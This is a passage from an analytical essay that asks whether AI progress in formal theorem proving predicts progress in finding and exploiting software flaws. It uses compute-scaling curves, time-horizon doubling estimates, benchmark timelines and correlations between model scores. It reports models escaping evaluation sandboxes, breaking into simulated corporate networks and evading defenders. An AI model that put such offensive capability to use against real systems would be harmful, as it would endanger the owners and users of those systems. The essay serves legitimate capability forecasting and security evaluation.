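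Exploit development most resembles proof search in its long chains of dependent steps. In the ExploitBench runs where Mythos Preview succeeded, it usually had its first building blocks within about 40 turns, where a turn is some reasoning and one tool use. It could read and write memory inside the sandbox by turn 60, and finished the exploit between turns 110 and 200. Each stage used the results of the previous one, as the main theorem in a long proof uses lemmas. A model that gets better at keeping track of a 7,000-line proof might well get better at keeping track of an exploit like this too.

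However, a lemma that Lean has checked always holds, while an exploit step that corrupts memory may work on only some runs. If each of five steps works 80% of the time, and failures are independent, the exploit works only about 33% of the time. An exploit writer therefore has to make each step reliable after getting it to work at all, and theorem proving offers no practice at improving reliability.

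Theorem provers don't face a defender who notices an attack and responds. AISI says its ranges have lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts, so the models' scores do not reflect this difficulty. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, measures evasion separately. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on vulnerability research and exploitation tasks and 52% on evasion, compared with 85% and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This fits the idea that skills unlike proving improve separately, although two models from one company are not enough to establish it. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's account of the protected browser. The two may have used different targets and different standards for what counts as hardened.

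### Volume in place of taste

Skilled auditors have a sense of which code deserves a closer look, sometimes called security taste. One explanation for agents' success is that they can make up for weaker taste by following many more leads. A model can trace far more paths through a large program than a person would have the time or patience for, and it loses little by following a bad lead, because running a program to test an idea often takes only seconds.

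Suppose an expert's suspicions are right one time in ten and a model's only one time in 200. The model has to test 20 times as many suspicions to find the same number of flaws. If each test costs a dollar, the model's tests cost about $200 per flaw, which is less than many companies pay a person for reporting one. Similarly, in *Antiproof*, only about one in 15 suspected flaws passed the crash oracle, but that still left a great many.

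Bad leads waste little effort in theorem proving too. Seed-Prover can try thousands of conjectures on a hard problem because Lean checks the proofs automatically. Both fields therefore suit a system that has mediocre judgement but can make many attempts. This would explain why they advanced together even if practice in one didn't improve performance in the other, so it favours a shared cause over transfer.

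The argument depends on a reliable oracle. When the rules are unwritten and a person has to judge each case, bad leads take up that person's time. Real flaws also create work for the people who have to fix them. According to Lbath and colleagues, Anthropic sent 3,216 reports directly to outside maintainers, who had fixed 165 of them by November 2026. Some of the others may have been recent, minor or wrong, but finding more flaws does not guarantee that anyone will fix them.

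Running more attempts also seems to help less with developing exploits than with finding flaws. Many searches for flaws can run in parallel, but the later stages of an exploit cannot begin until the earlier ones work. Lee and Brumley allowed 300 turns per run, and running out of turns was generally not why models failed. Most of the models that failed could trigger flaws and gain some control inside the sandbox, but they almost never escaped it. A stronger model did escape, given the same number of turns. If theorem proving predicts either half of exploit discovery, it is more likely to predict exploit development, because that depends more on completing a long line of reasoning.

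## How success grows with computing effort and over time

A model that fails to find a proof or an exploit can try again, so its score depends partly on how many tries the tester pays for. A forecaster has to separate this effect from real improvement in the models, because a bigger budget can raise the score as much as months of progress would.

### What repeated attempts buy

Researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems that a system solves at least once in k attempts. Take a single problem, and suppose each attempt has the same chance p of success, whatever happens in the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

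pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt (p = 0.01) has a 63% chance of solving it within 100 attempts and a 95% chance within 300. This only helps if an oracle, such as Lean's kernel or a crash detector, can distinguish a successful attempt from the failures.

For a single problem, the chance of success rises quickly with more attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, the overall chance goes from about 10% after 10 attempts to about 90% after 230. But benchmarks contain problems of very different difficulty. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems in five groups of 20, and the chance of success per attempt is 1 in 10 for the first group, 1 in 100 for the second, and so on down to 1 in 100,000. Ten attempts at each problem solve about 15 of the 100, a hundred attempts solve 35, a thousand solve 55 and ten thousand solve 75. Each tenfold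 increase adds about 20 because problems in each group take, on average, ten times as many attempts as those in the group before.

These results form a straight line on a graph where each step along the budget axis multiplies the budget by ten. If each attempt instead had a 1% chance of solving any given problem, ten attempts per problem would solve about 10% of the problems, a hundred would solve about 63% and a thousand would solve nearly all. Slow, steady gains can therefore come entirely from differences in difficulty between problems.

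The formula also assumes that p stays the same. An agent that reads its error messages may be more likely to succeed later in a run than at the start. For some problems, p may be so close to zero that no realistic amount of computing helps.

### Provers: the last few problems cost the most

Moalla and colleagues recorded the cost of each solution in the h1 experiments, in which a general model edits a Lean file until a validator accepts the proof. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, they solved 69.5% of PutnamBench at an average of $0.40 per problem, 82.4% at $0.69 and 89.0% at $1.08. With GPT-5.5, they solved 87.5% at $5.28, 95.5% at $6.63 and 99.7% at $9.17.

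These averages don't show how expensive the hardest problems are, because most problems add no further cost once the model solves them. GPT-5.5 left two problems unsolved, and the team made eight more attempts at each. Seven attempts succeeded on one problem, whose formal statement had been corrected before the new attempts, and one succeeded on the other. The team estimates that these extra attempts cost $5,839, nearly doubling the earlier total of about $6,160.

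Solving more research-level problems also gets expensive quickly. On FC100-solved, raising the limit per problem from $25 to $150 increased the number of problems Gemini 3.1 Pro solved from 66 to 73 out of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 66 with a limit below $9. Sometimes only a better model helps. Opus 4.7 failed to prove a theorem about groups of permutations in eleven attempts that cost $6,000 in total, but GPT-5.6 Sol proved it.

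How a system spends its budget also affects its success rate. On five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, letting one attempt run for longer gave an 82.5% success rate at an average cost of $138, including failures. Reaching at least that rate with three attempts at each problem cost $202, although repeated attempts reached higher success rates at larger budgets. A longer attempt can build on the lemmas it has already proved, which the pass@k formula doesn't account for.

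*EconProver* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how much extra attempts alone help DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small specialised prover, on miniF2F, a set of school-level competition problems. Going from 8 attempts to 32 raised the share of problems solved by 4.9 percentage points, or about 2.5 per doubling. Going from 64 to 128 added only 1.1 points, and the eight doublings from 32 to 8,192 added 7, less than one per doubling. Letting the model reason at length before each of 32 attempts added 7.5 points, with about 4% of the computing effort of 8,192 short attempts.

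Li and colleagues attribute the slowdown to redundancy. The first few words of a proof largely determine the approach, and after about 32 attempts the model rarely tried a new opening. If a theorem needs an opening that the model almost never writes, p is tiny and further attempts mostly repeat earlier failures. The model is old and small, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current systems, but any model that favours a few approaches will have the same difficulty.

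### Fuzzers: Böhme and Falk's law

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) found that the computing effort needed to find new bugs grows exponentially. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Finding each additional bug within a fixed time required multiplying the number of machines, perhaps doubling it. Finding the *same* bugs faster took much less extra effort, since twice as many machines found them in half the time. On a set of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, 512 machines would find in under a minute what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes.

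Böhme and Falk illustrate the difference with a hypothetical case. Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it runs its fuzzers on 2.5 million machines for a month and fixes the five critical bugs it finds. An attacker with the same fuzzers would then need about 250 million machines to find up to five more critical bugs in a month.

The explanation is the same as for the benchmark with five groups of problems. If bug i has a chance pᵢ of turning up on each input, the expected number of bugs a simple fuzzer finds after n inputs is the sum of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all the bugs. This is the pass@k formula summed over many targets. The fuzzer finds the easy bugs early, and the remaining ones are less and less likely to turn up on each input.

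Böhme and Falk rescaled the times in recorded runs instead of running hundreds of machines on each program, so a bug found after 64 minutes on one machine counted as found after one minute on 64. This assumes that machines share discoveries instantly and without overhead, which should make their estimates optimistic. But *UltraFuzz* (2020) describes a system in which adding machines sped up fuzzing more than proportionally, even with the overhead of sharing, and suggests that this may undermine the law. The extra speedup probably changes the number of machines needed to find each new bug more than it changes the shape of the curve. If doubling the machines tripled the speed, each new bug would still require multiplying the number of machines, but by a smaller factor.

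Results over time are similar. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment in which the amount of code reached grew roughly with the logarithm of time. Changing the method can matter more than running it for longer. In the projections of *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), fuzzers that mutate inputs without using information about the program stop finding vulnerabilities after a few months, while more creative methods are still finding new ones ten years later.

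### Agents: more tokens, longer tasks

Until late 2025, giving an agent more tokens rarely helped much, because models lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this changed when AISI and Irregular tested newer models on their private hacking tasks with 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget went from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. At the 50-million limit, a run cost only about $10 on average.

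AISI also tested seven models on its simulated networks. Performance again rose with the logarithm of the token budget, with no plateau up to 100 million tokens, and raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%. Models also improved over time at a fixed budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps needed to break into a corporate network completely, and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8.

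A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that it completes half the time. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, measured how this horizon changes with the token budget. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex was 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with 10 million, an increase of about 1.8 doublings. Lyptus estimates that the best models' horizon has been doubling every 5.7 months, so using five times the tokens raised the horizon about as much as ten months of new models did.

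### Do similar curves mean a shared mechanism?

Provers, fuzzers and agents all need much more compute for each further success. Fuzzers show this pattern without any reasoning, so it does not show that the three work in the same way. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives a linear relationship between accuracy and the logarithm of compute from a general model of reasoning, not specific to proofs or exploits, in which a system moves at random through a network of learned skills. Any search with a checker and a wide range of difficulties should produce roughly the same pattern, so the pattern alone gives little reason to expect progress in theorem proving to predict progress in exploit discovery.

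How the curves change between models is more informative. AISI attributes the early plateaus of older models to trouble keeping track of state, recovering from failure and planning far ahead. A model needs these abilities to finish a proof of several thousand lines. If each new model that makes better use of a large computing budget in Lean also does so in hacking tasks, a shared ability explains this better than the general mathematics of search.

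The curves also measure different things. A mathematician usually wants a proof of one particular theorem, whereas a bug-hunter can often accept whichever flaw turns up first. A system with a 1% chance of success at each of 1,000 targets will probably fail at any given one, but will succeed at about ten on average if it tries them all. A modest improvement at hard problems might therefore have little visible effect in mathematics and still uncover many more vulnerabilities.

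### Doubling times

Researchers often measure progress over time by time horizons instead of scores. They time human experts on a set of tasks, or estimate how long the tasks would take them. They then run a model on the same tasks and fit a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or sometimes 80%. Repeating this for the best models of each period gives a trend, usually stated as the time the horizon takes to double.

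Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied this method to hacking. He borrowed it from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which had used it for software engineering. AISI and Lyptus later made their own estimates. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives AISI's two estimates and a corresponding figure calculated from METR's software results.

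| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate required | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, five years to mid-2025 | Hacking | 50% | About 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, as of November 2025 | Hacking | 50% or 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, as of February 2026, from late 2024 | Hacking | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, from 2019 | Hacking | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
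| Lyptus, from 2024 | Hacking | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR's data, from late 2024 | Software | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

Most of these estimates suggest that progress sped up after 2024. But AISI's estimate fell from 8 months to 4.7 in three months, which more than doubles the growth it implies over the following year. Leaving out any one model moves the newer estimate only between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate depends more on the tasks. Only six of them take experts eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for those six. AISI also limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task, because without a limit they succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

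The horizons are even less comparable than the doubling times. Peters found a horizon of 6 minutes for the best models of mid-2025, and Lyptus found about 3 hours for those of early 2026. If these figures were comparable, the horizon would have doubled five times in about eight months, far faster than either study's trend. Peters based many of his human times on the fastest team in a hacking contest, whereas Lyptus worked with ten professional security experts. In a reply to readers, Peters (2025) agreed that using the fastest team's times could be a significant reason his horizons were so much shorter than METR's.

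### Why a score is not a horizon

Theorem-proving benchmarks usually report the share of problems solved. Converting that into a doubling time requires knowing how long each problem takes a person. Suppose a model's horizon doubles every six months, and a benchmark has problems that take people between 10 and 160 minutes, with equal numbers in each doubling of length. For simplicity, the model solves every problem shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Its score stays at zero until the horizon reaches 10 minutes, then rises by 25 percentage points every six months, reaching 100% after two years. The score then stays at 100%, even though the horizon keeps doubling every six months.

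If all the problems took between 60 and 120 minutes, the same model would go from 0 to 100% in six months. A sudden jump in a score may therefore mean only that the problems are similar in difficulty. Horizons have no fixed ceiling, but they become unreliable once models solve nearly all of the longest tasks.

It is also unclear which human time to use for a formal proof. A good student might solve a competition problem on paper in an hour and then need days to write the proof in Lean. Using the time on paper would give current provers a much shorter horizon than using the time in Lean. For hacking tasks, the human time is easier to define as the time an expert takes to obtain the required result, although it still depends on how fast the expert is.

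### Two records side by side

Subject to those cautions, the main results can go in one table. Many early exploit figures come from capture-the-flag contests, in which competitors break into a program or system to read a hidden string. Cybench is a set of such challenges at professional level, while CVE-Bench tests attacks on real flaws in web applications. In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) collects several companies' scores on both benchmarks. He planned to add the crash benchmark CyberGym because all of his longest tasks had come from contests.

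| Date | Proving | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| July–August 2024 | AlphaProof proves three of the five non-geometry olympiad problems | GPT-4o completes 1.7 of 32 steps on AISI's corporate network |
| 2025, before November | Best public provers solve 13% of PutnamBench, then Hilbert solves 70%; Seed-Prover proves five of six olympiad problems | Best models have a 6-minute horizon (July); GPT-5 scores 40% on CVE-Bench (August) |
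| November 2025 | Aleph Prover solves 76% of PutnamBench | Opus 4.5 scores 82% on Cybench; GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scores 80% on CVE-Bench |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | Aleph Prover solves 95% of PutnamBench, then 99% | Opus 4.6 has a 3-hour horizon and completes 9.8 of 32 steps |
| April–May 2026 | AlphaProof Nexus settles open Erdős problems | Mythos Preview completes AISI's corporate network and all six of its longest single tasks |
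| July–August 2026 | AxiomProver proves all six olympiad problems; Aleph Prover solves all of PutnamBench | |
| September–December 2026 | OpenAI resolves the Navier–Stokes problem; h1 settles eight open targets; Alpöge and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis | GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench and breaks into Zero Energy |

The later PutnamBench and olympiad figures come from Moalla and colleagues. They also report that GPT-5.6 Sol, in the simple h1 harness, proved all six 2026 olympiad problems for about $8 each.

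### Did proving come first?

The obvious way to test whether theorem proving is a leading indicator is to choose a score and see which field reached it first. Both fields reached about 75–80% in the same month, when Aleph Prover passed 75% on PutnamBench and general models reached about 80% on Cybench and CVE-Bench.

Machine theorem proving seems to have reached near-perfect scores before automated exploit discovery did. Aleph Prover had solved 99% of PutnamBench by January 6, 2026. Mythos Preview completed all of AISI's longest single tasks about three months later, but no model scored 100% on ExploitBench until the autumn, at least eight months after Aleph Prover's result.

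Contests between humans give much larger gaps between theorem proving and exploit discovery, and which field leads depends on the hacking milestone chosen. AlphaProof reached the standard of an olympiad silver medallist in July 2024, sixteen months before a general model could solve most of Cybench's professional-level challenges but eight years after Mayhem was invited to DEF CON's hacking contest. Both hacking milestones are reasonable ways to define "competing with experts".

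Automated exploit discovery also produced new findings earlier. XBOW was finding unknown flaws in companies' software without help by about June 2025, whereas AlphaProof Nexus reported its solutions to open Erdős problems in May 2026. This lead may only reflect an easier target, since unknown flaws in ordinary software are far more common than open conjectures that mathematicians have written down. If any new bug counts as a discovery, KLEE had already made some by 2008.

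Companies' safety thresholds don't establish the order either. *GPT-5.3-Codex* announced the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, but the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The date marks when OpenAI decided to be cautious, which may not be when the capability arrived.

The dates do not support a steady lead for theorem proving over exploit discovery. The strongest evidence for a lead comes from near-perfect scores, but even an eight-month gap is smaller than the ten months' worth of progress that GPT-5.3 Codex gained from a larger token budget. On PutnamBench, Aleph Prover went from 76% to 99% in five weeks while its reported cost per solved problem rose from $23 to $68, so some of the improvement came from spending more. A security benchmark run at a fixed budget would not have shown a similar rise.

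The way people use a model can matter as much as the budget. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes volunteers who struggled with hard hacking challenges in eight-hour sessions, even with chatbots based on the best models of August 2025. Novices using agents such as Claude Code could later solve all of those challenges. The models had improved in the meantime, and they could also run commands themselves instead of advising a person. The timing of the improvement in these trials therefore partly reflects the switch from chatbots to agents.

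There are also too few observations to estimate a lag between progress in proving and progress in exploit discovery. CVE-Bench has only two dated scores in this record, and PutnamBench scores have risen only once, from 13% to nearly 100%. One rise in each field gives only one measurement of the lag, however many scores are recorded during each rise. To know whether the lag is steady, a forecaster would need to see progress in proving speed up or slow down several times and progress in exploit discovery follow each time. PutnamBench and AISI's longest tasks can't provide this evidence, because PutnamBench scores have had almost no room to rise since January 2026 and scores on AISI's longest tasks have had none since Mythos Preview.

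Any lead from 2024 or 2025 may also no longer apply, because many of the best provers are now general models rather than specialists like AlphaProof. GPT-5.5, for instance, solved 670 PutnamBench problems in h1 and completed five of AISI's six longest hacking tasks in every attempt, even under the token limit. When one release brings both abilities, proof results give advance warning only if somebody publishes them before running the security tests.

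## Do models that prove better also exploit better?

Comparing models' scores uses more of the data than comparing the dates of first successes. If the models with the best mathematics scores also have the best exploit scores, a new proof result is evidence about a model's exploit skill, whichever ability appeared first. But general ability could explain both scores, because strong models are good at nearly everything.

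### Most tests rank models in a similar order

A rank correlation measures how similarly two tests rank the same models, ignoring the size of the gaps between scores. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table compares five models' results on ExploitGym with their scores on Epoch AI's general capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

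| Model | Release in 2026 | General index | Flaws exploited in ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April | 158.7 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | March | 156.5 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 155.9 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 155.0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | 154.6 | 12 |

The top two models have the same rank in both columns. Opus 4.7 ranks two places lower on exploits than on the index, and the last two models each rank one place higher. The squared differences add up to 6, so the rank correlation for the five models is 1 − (6 × 6)/(5 × 24) = 0.70. Random orderings would produce a correlation at least this high about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the two rankings are related.

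Epoch AI did the same calculation for a larger set of benchmarks, using every pair with at least five models in common. It sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. A model's rank on a mathematics benchmark therefore predicts its rank on an unrelated benchmark nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics benchmark.

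Epoch AI warns that these figures depend heavily on which models are in the sample. One of its benchmarks has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. A correlation of 0.68 could therefore reflect little more than newer models being better.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of time from the correlations between test scores. For 19 models with scores on five tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and code, he fitted a straight line to each test's scores by release date. The lines explained 47% to 72% of the variation. He then correlated how far models scored above or below the lines on each test. The average correlation fell only from 0.82 to 0.71, so models that score well for their date on one test tend to score well for their date on the others. Time may still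 explain some of the remaining correlation, because progress did not follow straight lines, but probably not all of it.

### One number for each model

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to measure what these tests have in common. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives its central formula:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The fit uses the values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

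Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model at 140 should score 12%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 should score 88%. A model at 170 should score only 10 percentage points more, because few problems are left to gain. Difficulty also explains how one model can have very different scores on two tests of the same subject. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini at its medium setting has an index value of about 142, and it scores 78% on a mock version of a US high-school mathematics contest but 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems.

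Epoch AI designed the index so that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index came out, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

The mathematics and software versions of the index keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit. They then recalculate each model's capability from its scores in one field alone. A model with a mathematics value of 160 and a general value of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model at 160, but less well on other things. The cyber version needs an extra step because the general index includes almost no security tests. Epoch AI first refits the whole index with 34 cyber benchmarks added, and then proceeds as for the other fields. (The June analysis of Mythos Preview pooled about fifteen.)

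These versions cannot show whether mathematics and exploit discovery improve at the same speed. Suppose that the general index rises 14 points in a year, its recent pace at the frontier, while typical scores go from 10% to 90% on a mathematics benchmark and from 40% to 60% on a security benchmark. The fit accounts for the difference by giving the mathematics benchmark a slope of about 0.31 and the security benchmark a slope of about 0.06, so both sets of scores correspond to a gain of 14 points. A forecaster who plotted the two indices would see parallel lines, but because the method makes them parallel, they would not be evidence that the fields advance in step. The indices can still show that a particular model is unusually good at one field for its general level.

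The mathematics benchmarks also mostly grade answers, not formal proofs. According to Our World in Data, a model taking FrontierMath submits its final answer as Python code and gets one point if the answer is correct. It can therefore earn the point by guessing correctly from a pattern or with an argument full of gaps, which Lean's kernel would reject. Answer-graded tests resemble exploitation more than formal proof does, because an exploit also only has to work, so the correlation between mathematics benchmarks and exploit benchmarks might overstate the correlation between formal proving and exploits. The difference between grading answers and grading proofs probably mattered more in 2025, when models were much better at prose mathematics than at Lean, than it does for a model like GPT-5.5, which is good at both.

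### What mathematics adds once general capability is known

A forecaster who already knows a model's general capability needs to know whether its mathematics score adds anything. Partial correlation is the standard tool for this. It uses general capability to predict each model's mathematics score and its exploit score, takes the amount by which the model beats or misses each prediction, and correlates those two amounts. If models that are surprisingly good at mathematics are also surprisingly good at exploits, the partial correlation is positive. There is a shortcut that needs only the three ordinary correlations:

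partial correlation = (r_mc − r_mg × r_cg) / √((1 − r_mg²)(1 − r_cg²))

The letters stand for mathematics (m), cyber (c) and general capability (g). Epoch AI's correlation study had no separate category for security, so its median correlation between benchmarks of different kinds, 0.68, stands in for r_mc here. The correlations with general capability are illustrative values. If they are 0.80 for both mathematics and cyber, the numerator is 0.68 − 0.64 = 0.04 and the denominator is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, so the partial correlation is +0.11. If they are both 0.85, the numerator is 0.68 − 0.7225 = −0.0425 and the denominator is 0.2775, so the partial correlation is −0.15.

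Proving scores could therefore correlate strongly with exploit scores yet add almost nothing to a prediction based on general capability. A correlation of 0.68 accounts for about 46% of the variation in exploit scores. After controlling for general capability, a partial correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1% of the remaining variation. If the partial correlation were −0.15, a model that was better at mathematics than its general capability implied would, if anything, be slightly worse at exploits than implied.

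The mathematics score is still useful to someone with no other evidence about a model, and the full 0.68 applies in that case. It loses its value only when better evidence of general capability is available.

Real data cannot yet show whether the partial correlation is positive or negative. The sign changes when the two correlations with general capability pass about 0.825, and nobody knows them that precisely. With 20 models, the 95% confidence interval around +0.11 would run from about −0.36 to +0.54. Distinguishing +0.11 from zero would take more than 300 models that differ in more than age.

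Using the ECI itself as the measure of general capability would also distort the result. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between its benchmarks and the index. Putting 0.90 into the formula gives a partial correlation of −0.68, which would suggest a strong trade-off between mathematics and exploit discovery. But the index includes those same benchmarks, which inflates their correlations with it. It also includes much mathematics and almost no security, so subtracting it from a mathematics score removes some of the mathematical skill that the forecaster wanted to study. A fairer calculation would use an index that excludes both subjects.

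The same problem affects Krakauer's attempt to see what remains after removing general ability. He used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models, which was 90% for his five tests. After he subtracted this sum, seven of the ten correlations between tests were negative, with an average of −0.24.

That average is not evidence of a trade-off. The weighted sum gives the five tests nearly equal weight, so each model's five leftovers must add up to about zero. This constraint makes their average correlation about −0.25, whatever the models are like.

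Among the leftovers, hard competition mathematics correlated positively with graduate-level science (+0.59), as did school arithmetic with writing short programs (+0.53), while arithmetic and graduate science had a strong negative correlation (−0.80). Competition mathematics and programming, the pair closest to the question here, had a leftover correlation of −0.24 for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and +0.14 for those released in the next six months. Each period had at most eight models, so the change of sign could easily be noise.

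### The Claude pattern

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for a similar pattern in a larger set of benchmarks. His first component captured about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was only borderline distinguishable from noise but easy to interpret. It gave large positive weights to tests in which a model works as an agent, such as operating a desktop computer or doing office tasks, and negative weights to two vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26).

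The five models with the highest values on this component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The component may therefore reflect the priorities of two companies more than two kinds of skill. Burnham also had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models, which makes a weak component harder to trust.

None of the heavily weighted tests covered security. But exploit development takes a hundred or more rounds of reading, running and revising, so it is much more like the agent tasks than like FrontierMath. If that resemblance matters, a model's surplus at agent work should predict its exploit skill better than its surplus at mathematics does.

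The domain indices showed a similar pattern by May 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude scored above their general level in software and below it in mathematics. In April 2026, a Claude model produced the largest known departure from the cyber trend.

### Did mathematics jump when exploits did?

Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview is seven months ahead of the cyber trend (90% interval 3 to 13) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5). Each lead is the time the trend would have taken to reach the model's score. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulated networks and a test on financial contracts that run as programs. Both models also "substantially exceeded" the trend in AISI's own measure, the time horizon, according to The Decoder's *New Claude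 Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

*How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from about a month after the model's announcement, gave very different estimates for cyber tests, putting Mythos Preview 0.75 months ahead and GPT-5.5 1.36 months ahead. Most of the disagreement seems to come from differences in the available evidence. Epoch AI notes that some early evaluations used a weaker version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, and that the two models scored close to the maximum on several of the tests used to compare them. Later results came from harder tests of the version that Anthropic's partners received. Epoch AI's figure is the better estimate for that version, but the disagreement shows that estimates of "months ahead" can change a lot when the tests change.

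If proving skill helped predict exploit skill even after accounting for general capability, mathematics scores should have jumped too. Epoch AI has published no general index value for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's launch document gave no FrontierMath score, and the 97.6% it reported on the US mathematical olympiad is too close to the maximum to count towards a mathematics index. The best substitute is Claude Fable 5, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as the public version of the Mythos model. It was released in June, two months after Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview may have lacked some of its mathematical skill.

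| Measure | Mythos family | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber index, distance from trend | Mythos Preview: 7 months ahead | 3 months ahead |
| General index, distance from trend | Mythos Preview: 1 to 2 months ahead (estimated); Fable 5: half a month ahead | 1 month behind; Pro version 1 month ahead |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | Fable 5: 88% | About 75% |

*How good is Mythos?* estimated Mythos Preview's general index from published scores. The other distances in that row follow from Epoch AI's values and its frontier trend of 14 points a year. For example, Fable 5 has a value of 162.5, and the trend for its release date is 162.0, so its lead is about two weeks of progress. The trend line includes Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, so it slightly understates their leads. Even so, general capability accounts for only a small part of a seven-month cyber lead.

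The FrontierMath scores come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The Mythos family was ahead of GPT-5.5 at both hard mathematics and exploits, as we would expect if the two abilities were positively linked. But the hardest tier has about 50 problems, so a lead of 13 percentage points is six or seven problems. That lead looks smaller than the one on ExploitBench, where only Mythos Preview ran code of its choosing in the main test.

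Compared with earlier Claude models, however, mathematics scores rose sharply. Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on FrontierMath's hardest tier early in 2026, and Fable 5 later scored 88%. Some of that gain may come from Epoch AI's corrections to errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, which raised scores generally. The best Claude score on ExploitGym rose about tenfold. General capability rose too. Opus 4.7 was more than three months behind the general trend in April. Fable 5 came out eight weeks later and scored 6.5 points higher on the capability index, a gain that normally takes frontier models five or six months.

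The answer depends on the comparison. Among Anthropic's own models, scores for general capability, mathematics and exploits all jumped together, which a much better general model would explain. Compared with the whole industry, only the cyber scores clearly left the trend, with no obvious jump in mathematics to match. Neither result shows a specific link between mathematics and exploits.

### Is software skill the better predictor?

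Claude models are better at software than their general level implies, and the leap in exploits came from a Claude model. Software scores may therefore deserve more of a forecaster's attention than theorem-proving scores. The link is plausible because writing exploits involves reading unfamiliar code, running it and debugging one's own programs. *How good is Mythos?* also found that Mythos Preview was about three months ahead of trend on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, compared with one or two months in general. The SWE-bench Pro lead is uncertain because the model may have memorised some of the solutions.

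The other Claude models don't fit this reading well. Opus 4.7 had the usual Claude surplus in software, but it exploited only 7 flaws in ExploitGym, while GPT-5.4 exploited 54 with nearly the same general index value. Opus 4.7 often gave up early, so its score probably understates what it could do, but the software surplus is not a very reliable predictor if it fails whenever a model gives up early. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.7 did about as well as GPT-5.5 in the early stages but failed to escape the sandbox.

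The mathematical weakness was also disappearing before the leap. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored within one point of their general level in mathematics, and Fable 5 led FrontierMath when it came out. Mythos Preview is therefore a poor example of a model that is weak at mathematics and strong at exploits. The argument that software skill is a better predictor of exploit ability than mathematical skill still rests mainly on the nature of the work. The other evidence comes from one company's habits and one exceptional model, so the argument is better treated as a hypothesis than as a basis for forecasts.

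### Why there is a common factor at all

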